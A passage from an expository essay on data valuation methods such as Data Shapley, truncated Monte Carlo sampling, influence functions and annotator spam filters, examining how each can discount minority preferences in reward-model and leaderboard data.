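Suppose clinics X and Y supply similar data about the majority of patients, while clinic Z supplies data about a small group. Without training data, the model is right 50% of the time. Data from either X or Y alone raises this to 80%, and data from both raises it to 84%. Z's data raises accuracy by one percentage point no matter when it is added, so the model reaches 85% with data from all three.

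| Order of arrival | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| X, Z, Y | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Y, X, Z | 4 | 30 | 1 |
| Y, Z, X | 4 | 30 | 1 |
| Z, X, Y | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Z, Y, X | 4 | 30 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 17 | 1 |

The Shapley values add up to 35 points, the full gain from 50% to 85%. Leave-one-out gives X and Y only 4 points each, because the model loses little by dropping one if it keeps the other, and it gives Z 1 point. Z gets about 11% of the credit under leave-one-out but less than 3% under Shapley. Both divisions are valid. Leave-one-out measures what the model would lose if one clinic withdrew now, while the Shapley value also counts what X would have been worth if Y had never taken part.

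### What truncation can do to a small group

Three clinics can form only eight sets, but the number doubles with each new contributor, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by sampling random orders of contributors, which they call truncated Monte Carlo. For each order, they add contributors one at a time, retrain the model and record the change in performance. They stop sampling once another 100 orders change the values by less than 5% on average.

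The truncation saves time within each order. Later contributors usually add little, so once performance is close enough to that of the full dataset, the algorithm gives the remaining contributors a contribution of zero. "Close enough" means within the noise of the evaluation set, which is how much a model's score would vary with a different draw of test items.

The shortcut works well on the whole. On datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough for an exact calculation, estimated values correlated with true values at 0.98 or higher. In larger synthetic datasets, measuring only the first quarter of each order gave a ranking that correlated at around 0.8 with the untruncated ranking. But the correlation across a whole dataset can be high even if the values of a few unusual contributors are badly wrong.

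Small groups could be among those contributors, although this is inferred from how the algorithm works and not from an experiment. Suppose the evaluation set in the clinic example has 1,000 patients, 25 of them from Z's group. If Z's data raises accuracy on those 25 from 50% to 90%, overall accuracy rises by the one point in the table. The standard error of an accuracy of 85% on 1,000 patients is about 1.1 points. When X and Y come first, the model is already at 84%, within one standard error of 85%, so the algorithm gives Z zero. This happens in two of the six orders, which lowers Z's value from 1 to 0.67, while X and Y keep their 17 points each.

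The loss would grow with the number of contributors who serve the majority. If there were 100 of them, and any 20 were enough to bring accuracy within the noise, Z would get zero in about four-fifths of the orders. The algorithm would also cut off many of the other 100, but only once they had almost nothing left to add.

A larger evaluation set would prevent this. With 10,000 patients, the standard error would be below 0.4 points, and Z's contribution would count in every order. A developer could also set a stricter tolerance or, as Miller recommends, compare the models patient by patient, which would make the one-point gain detectable.

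*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this inference. On a dataset about contraceptive choice, truncated Monte Carlo often gave lower values to underrepresented groups, in this case people with many children, so discarding the lowest-valued records would remove relatively more of theirs. The experiment does not confirm the inference, because it did not isolate the effect of truncation. An underrepresented group usually has little weight in the evaluation set too, and that alone could produce the same pattern.

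### Faces valued on a balanced test set

In their face experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a model to recognize a person's sex from a photograph. Only 21% of the training images were of women and 5% were of Black people. They valued all the training images on a test set balanced by sex and skin color.

Every image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth all showed women. Women appeared in only 21% of the images, so about 95% of the images of women must have ranked above every image of a man. Reweighting the training images by their values raised accuracy on the balanced population from 84.1% to 91.5%, almost halving the error rate.

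Women's images were scarce in training but made up half of the test set, and both facts raised the value of images that improved the model's performance on women. On a test set with the same mix as the training data, an improvement on women would have had a weight of 21% instead of 50%. Women's images might still have ranked fairly high, because the model had more left to learn about women. It is hard to say how much of the result came from scarcity and how much from the balanced test set without valuing the same images on both kinds of test set.

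In *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) also predicted sex from photographs. They trained on a large, skewed collection and valued its images using a smaller, balanced reference set. In a separate experiment, they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and drew the reference set from the same unbalanced data as the training set. In both experiments they compared two kinds of Shapley value, one for a training example's contribution to accuracy and one for its contribution to closing a gap between the sexes.

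For faces, the gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women. For income, it is the difference between the shares of male and female high earners whom the model correctly identified.

| How the training data was weighted | Faces: accuracy | Faces: gap | Income: accuracy | Income: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 77.2% | 26 points | 80.3% | 45 points |
| By value for accuracy | 79.3% | 10 points | 80.4% | 45 points |
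| By value for closing the gap | 79.9% | 3 points | 79.0% | 0.2 points |

Ordinary accuracy-based values removed more than half of the gap when the reference set was balanced, but left it unchanged when the set was unbalanced. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect from the weighted sum. The last row shows that a developer without a balanced reference set can change the performance measure instead.

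In the face task, the share of women the model classified correctly rose from 64% to 78% under the gap-based values, but the share of men fell from 90% to 81%. The best reweighting achieved only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from training on the balanced collection itself, which produced 90.9% accuracy and a gap of less than one point between women and men.

Photographs are also an easier case than preferences. Men and women presumably agree about which photographs show women, so a good enough model could satisfy both groups completely. No model can do that when two groups prefer opposite responses to the same prompt.

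### Patients valued on data from the same records

The hospital experiment used records from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014), which identified almost 70,000 hospital stays by people with diabetes. Ghorbani and Zou took a balanced subset and trained a model on 60,000 records to predict whether a patient would be readmitted. They divided the patients into 146 groups by gender, race and age, and valued each group as a single contributor. They describe no separate reference population, so the test set presumably came from the same hospital records and had roughly the same racial mix.

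Data Shapley assigned less value to data from racial minorities than to data from other patients, and more to data from older patients than to data from younger ones. It also tended to value women's data more than men's. The racial result is the opposite of the result for women in the face experiment. An obvious possible reason is that the two experiments used different test sets, and minorities presumably had little weight in the patient test set.

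Group size is another possible explanation. Each value is for a whole group, so a group with thousands of patients would tend to score higher than one with fifty even if every record were equally useful. This could also explain the result for older patients, if they outnumbered the younger ones. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a single minority patient's record is worth less than anyone else's, even by the experiment's own measure.

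The values were also very small. The model was right 58.4% of the time, and guessing would presumably give 50%. The gain of 8.4 points averages less than 0.06 points for each of the 146 groups. Accuracy measured on even 10,000 test patients would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, so truncation could have affected many of these values.

*What is your data worth?* also applies the method to institutions. UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people, gathered its data at 22 centers, and Ghorbani and Zou valued each center by how much its patients' data improved disease prediction. The Nottingham center's data received a negative value, meaning that adding it tended to make predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou trained on 80% of each disease's data and took the test set from the remainder, so they valued the centers on patients from the whole database.

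A center could have a negative value because it recorded its data badly or because its patients differed from the rest. In the second case, Nottingham's data might still have improved predictions for people in Nottingham. Valuing the center's data on all the test patients, and then on only its own test patients, would help to tell these explanations apart.

A center's value also depends on the type of model used. Ghorbani and Zou valued the 22 centers for ten cancers with three types of model. Averaged over the cancers, the rank correlation between any two types was between 0.32 and 0.52, and for one cancer the correlation between two of them was −0.17. A center ranked near the bottom under one model could be in the middle under another.

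Developers could use such values to decide whom to recruit. In another experiment on UK Biobank data, Ghorbani and Zou valued 1,000 patients for cancer prediction and trained a second model to predict patients' values from their characteristics. They then used the second model to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000. Adding patients with high predicted values improved the cancer model faster than adding patients at random, and adding those with low predicted values could make it worse. This is an efficient way to spend a recruitment budget only if the test set represents the people the model will serve.

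### Noise in the evaluation set

Noisy records in an evaluation set can distort values even when the set has the right mix of people. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (July 2026), Shen, Yang and Liu added random noise to the features of validation examples and left the training data unchanged. The Shapley values of the training examples moved toward zero, and fewer were positive. This happened on synthetic data and on real datasets, including one on credit card defaults.

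Shen and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new example from the most similar training examples. Noise moves a validation example slightly, so different training examples become its nearest neighbors and receive the credit. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions tend to cancel out as a result. Further from the boundary, the credit becomes less concentrated and fewer training examples receive a positive value.

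They also propose a correction that treats validation examples near the boundary separately from the others. It rescales the values to restore their original spread, then shifts them until the original share of them is positive. This brought the values much closer to the originals on six real datasets. But the correction uses the spread and the share of positive values from the clean validation set, which a developer with only noisy data would not know.

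Shen and colleagues did not study preference data or demographic groups, but if their result carried over, noise that affected one group more than others would act somewhat like a reduction in that group's weight. For example, a developer might evaluate a model on English prompts that were badly machine-translated into Swahili. If Swahili speakers made up 10% of the evaluation set and the errors halved the measured value of everyone's feedback to them, they would influence the total about as much as a group making up 5%, though a table of the set's demographics would still show 10%.

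### Replacing the validation set with a reference distribution

A validation set is only a sample, and some newer methods define value relative to a whole population. Distributional Shapley, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2020, averages a data point's Shapley value over many training sets drawn from the same population. This addresses a problem for data markets, where a record may be much less or more valuable in the buyer's dataset than in the seller's. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, under certain stability conditions, a small change in the population changes the values only slightly.

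Their method removes the dependence on one particular training set, but someone still has to supply the performance measure, and that choice can matter a lot to unusual people. In a simple example from the paper, where the goal is to estimate a population's average, a person's value falls with the square of their distance from that average, and someone far enough away gets a negative value. This makes sense if only the average matters, but it would be a poor way to pay people for information about how much a population varies.

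*Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) values data vendors directly by how close their data is to a reference distribution. It models each vendor's data as a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from the reference distribution and a share ε from another source, called the outlier component. The vendor's value is −ε times the distance between the outlier component and the reference. A vendor loses value for any departure from the reference, whether the cause is corrupted data or honest data about different people.

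Xu and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may disagree about the right reference, or that none may be available. In such cases they suggest using an equal mixture of all the vendors' data, which is the safest choice against the worst case if the buyer knows nothing about the vendors. Using this mixture lowered the correlation between the values assigned to vendors and the performance of models trained on their data from 0.76 to 0.56 on one image task, and from 0.84 to 0.77 on census income data.

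A buyer who uses an equal mixture of vendors as the reference weights each group by the number of vendors that recruit from it. Suppose nine vendors recruit from a majority and one recruits from a minority. The mixture is then 90% majority data, and by Xu and colleagues' measure the minority's vendor is nine times as far from it as each of the others. If the reference were half majority and half minority data, all ten vendors would be equally far from it.

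In *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) extend this approach to annotators. They train a small model on each annotator's labels and score how well the model fits a "gold standard" validation set. An annotator's weight in later training grows exponentially with this score. With 16 annotators and the paper's recommended settings, an annotator who scores 0.5 higher than another gets 7.4 times the weight. Nguyen and Nguyen treat differences in quality between annotators as label noise, which is reasonable if every item has a correct label and the gold standard contains it.

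### What "equitable" covers

A Shapley value is not necessarily a fair price for data, although Ghorbani and Zou call their valuation equitable and introduce the problem by noting proposals to compensate people for the data they generate. The conditions it meets all take the performance measure as given. Someone could value the same photographs on a test set that is 79% male and again on a balanced one, and both sets of values would meet every condition, even if they ranked the photographs quite differently.

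Data Shapley assigns equal values to data points that contribute equally under the chosen performance measure. If one image improves predictions for women and another improves predictions for men by the same amount, they get equal values only if the test set gives the two groups equal weight. Otherwise, their contributions are unequal by that measure, and the rule allows unequal values. "Equitable" therefore describes how the method divides credit after someone has chosen how to measure contributions.

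The caveats in *Data Shapley* support this narrow reading. The paper acknowledges that data with little value in one context could be very valuable in another, and that some settings may call for different or additional conditions. It does not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, partly because that value leaves out considerations such as privacy and people's personal connection to their data.

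In practice, payments would be sensitive to the choice of performance measure. Diehl and Wilson scaled Shapley payouts to average one unit per contributor, then varied the measure within a range they considered reasonable. Most people's payouts changed considerably. An evaluator could also choose a measure that favored a whole group, without some members' losses canceling out others' gains. Diehl and Wilson tested this on randomly formed groups. It would probably be even easier to favor a demographic group whose members' data improves the model in similar ways.

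## When disagreement is scored as error

With influence functions, developers can value every record using a single trained model, so they can use the method on reward models that are too large to retrain repeatedly. Researchers have used it mainly to find bad labels. But a harmful score can come from a careless judgment or from a considered one by someone whose taste the validation set leaves out, and the score does not distinguish between them.

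### Estimating the effect of one judgment

Start with a trained reward model, whose parameters minimize the average training loss, and give one record a little extra weight. The parameters shift in the direction that lowers the loss on that record. This direction comes from the record's gradient, a list of how fast its loss changes with each parameter. The size of the shift depends on the curvature of the training loss, because a sharply curved loss means that the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place. A matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, describes this curvature. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives the effect on the validation set:

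influence of i = −(gradient of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of loss on i)

A record has positive influence if giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, so positive scores mark harmful records. With n training records, a record's leave-one-out value is roughly its influence divided by −n.

The model in the earlier example was trained on 900 comparisons from people who choose A and 100 from people who choose B, so it gives A a probability of 90%. If the gap between the two scores is the only parameter, the Hessian is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gradient is −0.1 for a record choosing A and +0.9 for a record choosing B. The validation gradient is the predicted probability of A minus the share of the validation set that chose A.

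| Share of validation set choosing B | Validation gradient | Influence of a record choosing A | Influence of a record choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.80 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.30 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

The same judgment for B is harmful in the first row and very helpful in the last. Whichever answer the validation set favors, a judgment for B has nine times the influence of a judgment for A, because the model's prediction error on it is nine times as large. A minority's records therefore tend to receive the most extreme scores.

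In a real reward model the Hessian is far too large to invert. The model that Min and colleagues trained had 42 million adjustable parameters, so its Hessian would have more than a quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse with an average of simple matrices, one for each training record:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × Σ (I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv))

Here v is a record's gradient, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The formula needs only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 while roughly preserving those dot products. This made the calculation about 2.5 times faster and cut the storage for 100,000 records from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes. The approximation may get worse as models grow, and nobody can check it against exact values on a large language model.

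### Finding annotators who reward length

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. To simulate annotators who reward length, they made the longer response the winner in a fifth of the records, which reversed about 980 labels (6.56% of the total). They validated on 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the original annotator had chosen the shorter response.

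The influence scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that a reversed record ranked as more harmful than an unaltered one 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Methods based on the model's uncertainty or on a record's distance from the validation data reached 58% to 62%.

To catch 80% of the reversed labels, a developer would also have to flag 34% of the others. This would flag about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 original ones, so roughly six out of seven flagged labels would be choices a person had really made.

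The researchers then replaced the validation set with 3,492 held-out comparisons in which the annotator had chosen the longer response. The AUC fell to 0.202, about as far below 0.5 as 0.80 is above it, so the reversed labels now looked more helpful than the rest. The researchers suggest that the scores were tracking length instead of quality. This could also be true with the concise set, which selects responses by length too. Annotators chose the longer response in 57% of the held-out comparisons, so the concise set represented the less common choice.

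A concise validation set from a different source worked less well, with an AUC of 0.62. It contained 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, a dataset with prompts from real ChatGPT users and responses from a newer model. Min and colleagues conclude that the validation data should closely resemble the training data. This is sensible for detecting errors, but such a validation set will usually leave out the same people as the training data.

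The researchers also searched the original data, without any simulated bias. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged the 100 records with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones, without seeing the original labels.

| Records | Judges disagreed with the label | Judges agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method clearly finds labels that these judges would reject. The study calls the 47 "mislabeled", and some probably are mistakes, since its examples include accurate responses that lost to misleading ones. But Anthropic had let its annotators decide for themselves what counted as helpful. Nobody asked the original annotators whether they would make the same choice again, so the survey cannot separate their mistakes from differences in taste.

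Correcting the flagged labels helped one side at the other's expense. The table shows the accuracy of reward models on the two validation sets.

| Training labels | Comparisons the shorter response won | Comparisons the longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Same, after reversing the most harmful 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

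After the correction, the model was better than one trained on the original labels at predicting choices of shorter responses, but worse at predicting choices of longer ones. On average across the two sets, weighted by size, all three models were right less than half the time. The results are therefore better evidence of whom the correction favored than of whether it improved the model.

### A novice or a minority

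In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to teach one simulated annotator to judge like another. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated annotator multiplies these ratings by personal weights, adds them up and prefers the response with the higher total. "Alice" is an expert with time to label only 432 pairs, and "Bob" is a novice who labels 8,218.

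| | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.04 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |
| Bob (one of five versions) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Alice's weights had worked well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The researchers drew Bob's weights at random and kept five versions that agreed with Alice on 70% to 80% of pairs. All five versions of Bob like long answers, which Alice dislikes.

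The procedure trains a reward model on Bob's labels and computes each label's influence on the loss over Alice's labels. It classes the more harmful half of Bob's labels as likely mistakes. It then fits a standard classifier to separate the two halves and uses the classifier's weights as Bob's new weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and as few as 50 of Alice's labels were enough to guide him.

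The fixed split overstates Bob's mistakes even by Alice's standard. He agreed with her on about 73% of pairs at the start, so the split counted at least 23% of his labels as likely mistakes even though they matched hers.

Bob also never misjudges a response. The experiment gives him and Alice identical ratings of correctness and the other qualities, so they differ only in what they care about. Suppose two answers are equally correct and coherent, but one scores a point higher on complexity and three points higher on verbosity. Alice prefers the shorter answer by 0.52, and Bob prefers the longer one by 12.1.

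Now suppose Bob belongs to a minority who want full explanations, perhaps because they use the assistant to study. His labels and every influence score would be the same as before, so the procedure would still class half of his judgments as likely mistakes and move his weights toward Alice's. If Bob had supplied the validation set and Alice the training data, it would have moved her weights toward his.

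Min and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks where expert judgment is scarce. Correcting one person's judgments toward another's makes sense when the other person knows better, as a doctor usually does about a diagnosis. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real novices might also rate a response's correctness differently from experts. The experiment doesn't include those differences, though they are the ones that most deserve correction.

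### Keeping only the middle

A validation set may be a poor guide even to the people it represents. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues proposed a truncated influence function in October 2025 that discards the training pairs with the best scores as well as those with the worst. They simplified the calculation by ignoring curvature, so a pair's score in their version is the dot product of its gradient with the average validation gradient, and higher scores are better.

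Researchers drew 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs at random from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from GPT-4's scores of responses. They divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on 300 test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first but then raised it, apparently because the models learned a narrow set of preferences too strongly. Only training on the middle third lowered it steadily.

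Computing these scores took about 10 hours for a model with a billion parameters, so the main experiments used two faster measures. One is how much lower the loss on a pair is under a model trained on the validation set. The other is how strongly the current model already favors the chosen response. Computing both took about five minutes. The researchers kept pairs that scored in the middle range on both measures.

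The validation set in these experiments was a fifth of UltraFeedback, sampled to have the same spread of GPT-4 score gaps as the rest. Models trained on 52% to 64% of the remaining data beat the starting model more often than models trained on all of it, with a win rate 13.58 points higher on average. Training on the discarded pairs alone gave worse results than training on everything.

These are good results for efficiency, but they provide little evidence about diverse people, because the preferences in both the training and validation data came from GPT-4's scores and language models judged the final answers. A minority's preferences could have disappeared from the selected data without lowering the win rate.

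Discarding the records with the highest and lowest influence scores may not protect a minority either. In the worked example, records choosing B had the most extreme influence whether the validation set contained too few people who prefer B or too many, so this rule could discard them either way. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and in a real dataset many other kinds of records would also have extreme scores.

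In a test of random errors that reversed 10% to 40% of the validation labels, the selected data often still beat the full dataset. But random reversals mostly weaken the validation gradient, while drawing the validation set from one group shifts the gradient's direction toward that group's preferences.

A developer can also choose a target openly. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data to train specialized reward models, each for a chosen target dataset. A record that gets little weight for one target can get a lot for another, so the developer doesn't have to call it noise.

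### Spam filters and honest dissent

Many annotation projects exclude annotators entirely instead of removing individual records. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticizes the common assumption that annotators are noisy sensors of one true label. The assumption also appears in work on preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) acknowledges that preference data depends on subjective evaluation, but uses Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, to estimate how much of the data is noise.

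Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what such filters do to honest dissenters. They needed datasets that included every annotator's answers and identified known spammers. Of the 22 they considered, only two met these conditions and were still available.

| | DICES-350 | Survey of Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate 350 items for harmful language | Answer 16 questions about crowdwork |
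| Scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 | 40 |

The original projects had identified spammers from several kinds of evidence, including attention checks and time spent. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether three common filters could identify the same spammers from their answers alone. MACE is a statistical model in which an annotator either gives the true answer or spams. CrowdTruth scores people by their agreement with others, with some allowance for ambiguous items. The third filter averages each person's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with every other annotator. The researchers ranked people by each score and removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked.

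On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest person subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every threshold were honest. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

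Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average rating of each item moved away from the honest annotators' average. The remaining answers usually became less varied, especially under CrowdTruth.

Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so they were less random than honest people. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with others more often than an honest person with unusual views does. In tests with simulated spammers, CrowdTruth, kappa and MACE all worked well against random clicking. CrowdTruth and kappa failed against spammers who always gave the most common answer, and MACE caught them on only one of the two datasets.

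Two datasets are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and the original projects may have misclassified some people. Neither dataset contains comparisons between pairs of responses, but the problem should carry over to preference data, because any filter that rewards agreement with the whole pool will give low scores to a minority that often disagrees with it.

Filtering may also change how people answer. Munir and colleagues report that annotators in insecure work often put complying with the client ahead of giving their honest opinion, to avoid losing pay. A project that penalizes disagreement could then record a consensus that its annotators do not hold.

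### Answers without a preference behind them

Some disagreement is noise, and keeping all of it has a drawback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which come from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

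People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The same person might find a model's refusal to take sides balanced one day and evasive another. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such answers as weak evidence of what a person values, and non-attitudes as no evidence.

They looked for both in PRISM, where some participants had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classifications are judgments about people's states of mind. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't be used to estimate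 how common non-attitudes are.

A second test used data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

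One study reports that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, so removing them made the overall ratings stricter.

The inconsistency measure behind this result compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of prompts. It does not use repeated questions. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at about 80 counts as more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 70 to a request for pupils' personal details, though the second person may be paying closer attention. The filter may therefore favor people who judge whole themes as harmful, which could explain some of the difference in strictness.

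The 18.6% figure also seems to combine two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The total is 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent annotators alone appears to have changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

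Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so this filter would probably not remove most of any one demographic group. But the people it excludes tend to see less harm, so it would still remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models. Their repeated ratings and reworded prompts are good evidence that some annotations are unstable, but the changed verdicts are much weaker evidence that the excluded ratings were noise.

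### Telling noise from dissent

Ordinary preference data often cannot show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that this can happen even when anonymous choices between two responses reveal which one people prefer overall. It proposes asking some annotators the same question again and letting them decline to choose. The table shows three populations that would all choose response A 70% of the time, assuming that only indifferent people decline.

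| Population | Same choice when asked twice | Decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A, 30% always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A, 60% are indifferent and guess | 70% | 60% |

Only the first population contains a minority with a stable preference for B. In the third population, a reward model that learned to account for the 30% who chose B would be learning from guesses.

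Repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, which adds $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but for someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time, 20 repeats still leave a standard error of about nine percentage points. Pooling the repeats of 50 people reduces it to about one point, so the test is better for judging a group's reliability than for dismissing individuals. Developers should also apply it to everyone, since people who agree with the majority may be guessing too.

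The repeated question should show the two responses in the opposite order, because otherwise a spammer who always clicks the left-hand response would look perfectly consistent. Fleisig and colleagues recommend recording time spent and including questions with a known answer, which can catch other careless annotators without penalizing unusual tastes.

Annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated questions cannot detect this difference in interpretation, and suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items. Clearer instructions might remove such a disagreement without anyone changing their values.

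Agreement within a group is another way to tell disagreement from error. Suppose minority members choose B 90% of the time and majority members choose A 90% of the time. Two minority members will agree on 82% of comparisons, but a minority member and a majority member will agree on only 18%. Someone who clicks at random will agree with anyone about half the time. A filter based on agreement with the whole pool would therefore remove the minority before the random clicker. Scoring each person against their best-matching group instead would keep the minority.

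Demographic groups may be too broad for this purpose, given how much their members disagreed in the US–German study. A developer could instead group annotators by their past choices, but would have to check that they also agree on new items, because some people will have matched by luck. The test also cannot help a person whose views nobody else in the pool shares, so asking that person the same questions again is a better test.

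Some projects separate errors from disagreement when they clean their data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logical inconsistencies but keeps differences in judgment that leave "the core preference relationship" intact. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is being inconsistent. But two people who prefer opposite responses may each be consistent, and a rule that keeps only differences in how strongly people prefer the same response might not keep opposite preferences.

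Influence functions can also help separate mistakes from differences in taste if the developer calculates them separately for each group, since a single overall score can hide opposite effects. A record that raises the loss for every group is probably a mistake, while one that raises it for some groups and lowers it for others more likely reflects a difference in taste. The reversed labels in the length experiment fit the second pattern, because they looked harmful on the concise validation set and helpful on the verbose one.

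Separate validation sets need not be large. In the length experiment, detection improved little beyond 50 validation records, though detecting subtler differences in taste would probably take more. The developer should also repeat the calculation over several training runs. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites research finding that influence estimates in deep models vary considerably with the random choices made in training and should be trusted only when they are consistent across runs.

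## Ranking chatbots with a census-weighted panel

Leaderboards rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A chatbot's score is an average over voters, so its rank depends on who votes, just as the value of an annotator's feedback depends on whose judgments make up the evaluation set. On most leaderboards, anyone who visits the site can vote. A project called HUMAINE instead recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted their judgments to match the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom.

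### Who votes on public leaderboards

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank the chatbots from these votes. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

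Nobody seems to know much about these voters. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. LMArena describes a community that also includes students and everyday users. Neither description comes from a survey, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) noted that there were no studies of the average user. The published votes do not include voters' demographics (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026), so outsiders cannot reweight the votes by age or ethnicity.

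LMArena's prompts provide some indirect evidence that the site attracts technical people. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that mathematics and coding made up 21% of LMArena's English conversations in samples from 2024 and 2025. Among ChatGPT users, that share fell from 12% to 5.1% over roughly the same period. However, some visitors may bring harder questions to LMArena because it is built for testing.

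The French government runs a similar site, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*. The site has collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts are in French. Visitors do not need an account and give almost no personal information. This makes it easy to take part, but the developers acknowledge that it also prevents them from correcting for self-selection.

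Language is one of the few voter characteristics visible in the public votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) uses votes on 52 models to compute separate rankings for different language families. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Part of the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model, so chance could explain some of the largest shifts.

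### Recruiting the voters

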